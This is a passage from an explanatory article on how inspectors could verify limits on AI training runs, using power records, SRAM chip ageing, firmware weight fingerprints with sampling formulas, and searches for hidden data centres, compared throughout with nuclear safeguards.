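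These records are most useful for checking a claim that chips were switched off. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would draw about 16 megawatts, so secretly running them full-time for a month would add more than 11 million kilowatt-hours to the site's total. The records help less if the site had permission to run inference, because it would have used a lot of electricity anyway. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation.

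Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the meters. This assumption is reasonable when a government is checking a private company, but less so when the suspect is a government that controls the utility. Some large industrial sites also generate their own power, so the evidence of their electricity use is in the power plant's accounts rather than on the utility's meter.

### Wear on the chip

Chips also age with use, which changes the values that static memory (SRAM) holds when it is switched on. Each SRAM cell has two halves that keep each other in a stable state. When the power comes on, the half that switches faster determines whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1. Holding the same value for a long time slows one half, making the cell more likely to start with the opposite value. Many programs store more zeros than ones, so the start-up values across the whole memory gradually shift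 toward ones as the chip is used.

In *Silicon Dating*, Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) used this drift to identify second-hand chips sold as new. They used heat and high voltage to age microcontrollers, the small chips inside appliances and medical devices, by the equivalent of five years. Their method was right 84.1% of the time without knowledge of the software and 92.0% with it. After the equivalent of five months, the figures were 72.9% and 82.8%.

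Chips that age naturally show the effect too. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2023) tested 154 microcontroller boards that researchers had used for two to 18 months. Its estimates of how long each board had been in use were off by 24% on average.

There seem to be no published tests of this kind on GPUs or other AI accelerators, and the method may not work as well on them. The microcontrollers in the main *Silicon Dating* tests had only 512 bytes of memory, which often held the same values for as long as a program was in use. An AI chip uses its SRAM mostly for data that changes constantly, and a cell that spends equal time at 0 and 1 doesn't drift. Inspectors would also have to read the memory before the start-up software overwrites it. Most of the measurable change happens in the first three or four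 months, so inspectors probably couldn't detect an extra month of secret work on a two-year-old chip.

Even a good ageing test would not tell inspectors whether a chip had been used for training or inference, which is their main question, because both could cause similar wear. The wear does carry some information about what ran, since knowing the software raised the accuracy in *Silicon Dating*, but this works best on a chip that has run only one program. The test might be more useful for checking a claim that new chips had never left storage. The evidence would be hard for the host to remove, because Williams and colleagues found that reversing even a little of the wear takes a long time.

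### Making chips record a trace

If computing leaves no good trace by itself, governments could require chips to make one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way (Chinchilla is a language model). During training, each chip holds part of the model in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (built-in software) would briefly stop the chip and copy that part to the host's storage. It would also calculate a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact data can produce, and save it as a fingerprint where the host can't change it. The random timing would prevent the host from loading a permitted model just before each recording.

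Inspectors would later pick chips at random from a list of serial numbers, confirm that each chip is the right one, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The host would then have to match each fingerprint to a record of the training run that produced it, including the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. To test the record, the two sides would rerun parts of the training on computers they both trust. A host that cannot account for a fingerprint would be in much the same position as a government that cannot account for a particle. Pausing the run before a visit would not help the host hide it, because the fingerprints would already be on the chips.

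Baker and colleagues suggest a way to keep such records in memory that needs constant power. Inspectors would give the chip a password when it starts and ask for it back later. If the password was missing, they would know that the chip had restarted and might have lost its records. Alternatively, the chip could regularly send out its records and limit its functions if it received no confirmation.

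#### How many chips to check

Shavit's formula for the number of chips that inspectors must check in each period is:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (T_m / T)

q = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

H is the limit on a training run, in operations. C is the number of chips the host owns, a is the number of operations each chip can do in a day, and f is the number of fingerprints each chip records in a day. The run lasts T days, and inspectors want to catch it with probability p within T_m days of its end. q is the share of chips that hold an incriminating fingerprint.

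Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations and the host owns 100,000 H100s, each of which does 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day. Reaching the limit takes about 115,700 days of work by a single chip, or 30 days on about 3,860 chips, which is 3.9% of the total. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of recording at least one in 30 days. So q is about 3.7%, and for a 90% chance of detection the inspectors need:

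s = ln(0.1) / ln(0.963) ≈ 62 chips a month

This is the same formula used for swipes. If each try has a 3.7% chance of a hit, 62 tries give a 90% chance of at least one. The formula is more reliable for chips because inspectors can sample them at random from a list, whereas neighboring surfaces tend to be contaminated together. Training more slowly barely helps the host. A run spread over a year needs only about 320 chips, but inspectors return every month, so they still need to check only about 63 each time.

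Fingerprints from before a run passed the limit don't prove a violation, because the host could have stopped the run at that point. As H is defined, the 90% chance of detection therefore applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. To have the same chance of catching a run that just reaches 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to set H at half that number and check about 125 chips a month.

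Recording fingerprints also slows training, because the chips work in step and all of them may have to wait when one stops. If each stop lasted one second, a run on 3,860 chips would stop about 386 times a day and lose less than half a percent of its time. A run on all 100,000 chips would stop 10,000 times a day and lose about 12%, so very large runs would need to record fingerprints less often.

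Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check enough chips to catch a run of this size anywhere in the world, slightly fewer than the IAEA's 280. Shavit assumed there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the number of chips, so it would roughly double if these chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

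### What developers have built since

Researchers have worked on parts of this proposal, but no AI chip seems to record fingerprints in its firmware. In April 2026 Ansari classed cryptographic proof of training as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware mechanisms, and the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread.

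The closest working system is the software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), designed to let researchers prove how they trained a published model. At every training step, it adds a compressed fingerprint of the model's parameters and a hash of the training data to a signed chain of records. It also reruns a random sample of the steps, 1% in the main tests, to check that the recorded result follows from the declared data and method. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to affect the model. In the largest test, it made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory.

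This suggests that fingerprinting need not be very slow, at least for small models. But the trainer has to choose to run the software, which also relies on a scrambled program that the trainer is assumed to be unable to alter. The software can show what happened in a declared run, but it cannot rule out that the same chips did other training while it was off. Ruling that out would require recording in firmware that the host cannot switch off.

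Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip's firmware to distinguish training from the scientific calculations that owners also run on AI chips. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt at first, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest. Many older chips also lack the security features the scheme needs.

### Finding the chips first

Inspectors can't examine chips they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. As the computing needed for a violation shrinks, they expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before other parts of an agreement do.

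Parshall estimated how many visits it would take to find part of a training run hidden in ordinary American businesses. Each hidden site has 16 H100s, the most that one draft treaty would let an owner keep without registering them. A run of 10^26 operations would need 131 such sites to finish within two years. About 235,000 businesses use enough electricity to hide one, on the assumption that the extra load would be noticeable at any business using less than five times as much as the chips. The number of visits over the two years is:

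k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

N is the number of possible hiding places, S the number of hidden sites and g the chance of finding at least one. The chance that inspectors recognise the chips when they visit the right place is d. If g is 95% and inspectors never miss, they need about 5,300 visits, or 2,649 a year. If they recognise the chips only half the time, they need twice as many:

| Size of run, in operations | Hidden sites | Visits a year if inspectors always recognise the chips | If they do so 75% of the time | If they do so 50% of the time |
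|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 32,149 | 48,224 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 3,532 | 5,297 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 356 | 534 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they require more sites, and inspectors need to find only one of them. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

Nobody has measured how often inspectors would recognise hidden chips. A host could switch them off, move them before the visit or disguise them as ordinary servers, and a host that fools one team may well fool the next. The electricity check that narrows the search also misses some hidden sites. In a test with real meter data, Parshall's simplest version missed 17 to 26% of them. Allowing for those misses would multiply the number of visits by about 1.9, from 5,297 a year to roughly 10,000.

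Finding 16 chips would not prove a violation either, because the draft treaty allows an owner to keep that many unregistered. Inspectors would have to show that the chips had worked together with others elsewhere. They would need logs, network records or fingerprints to do this, and a host that hid its chips would probably have removed all of that evidence.

### How these traces compare with a swipe

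| Trace | Does it form without the host's help? | How long it lasts | What it shows | What it could reveal about other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium particle | Yes | Often decades, unless the host removes the surface | What the material is, and sometimes how someone processed it | The isotopes of other material in the room |
| Files and logs | Often, but the host can turn logging off | Until the host deletes them | Exactly what ran | Models, data and customers |
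| Electricity records | Yes, if the site buys its power | As long as the utility keeps them | How much power the site used, and when | Working patterns |
| Chip wear | Yes | Probably years | That the chip was in use, and very roughly for how long | Very little |
| Weight fingerprints | No, the firmware must be in place first | As long as the chip's protected memory | Which training run used the chip | Little by themselves, but much more once the host explains them |

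The biggest advantage of particles is that they are left behind without anyone arranging it in advance, as with the uranium inspectors found on Iraqi equipment in 1991. Fingerprints require firmware on the chips, so inspectors could not use them to learn about training that took place before the firmware was installed, or on chips that never had it.

A working fingerprint system would still have one advantage over swipes, because a clean-up would be harder to hide. A clean swipe may mean only that somebody washed the walls, but inspectors would have a list of the chips that should exist. If a host destroyed a chip to get rid of its fingerprints, inspectors would find it missing, and most ways of tampering with a chip leave physical damage. Clean results from 62 randomly chosen chips would therefore be hard to dismiss as the result of a clean-up.

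Fingerprints would also be more specific than particles, because the record behind each fingerprint would show how much computing went into the model and what data the host used.

A hash reveals almost nothing about a model, but to explain it the host has to provide the training record, which makes secrets harder to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that in some possible futures such information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic, because governments have let inspectors near their secrets before. Under New START, a US–Russian arms treaty, hosts put soft covers over the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The equivalent for AI would be a computer that checks the training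 record and reports only whether it matches the hash. Both sides would have to trust that computer, and the host would have to load its most valuable models onto it.
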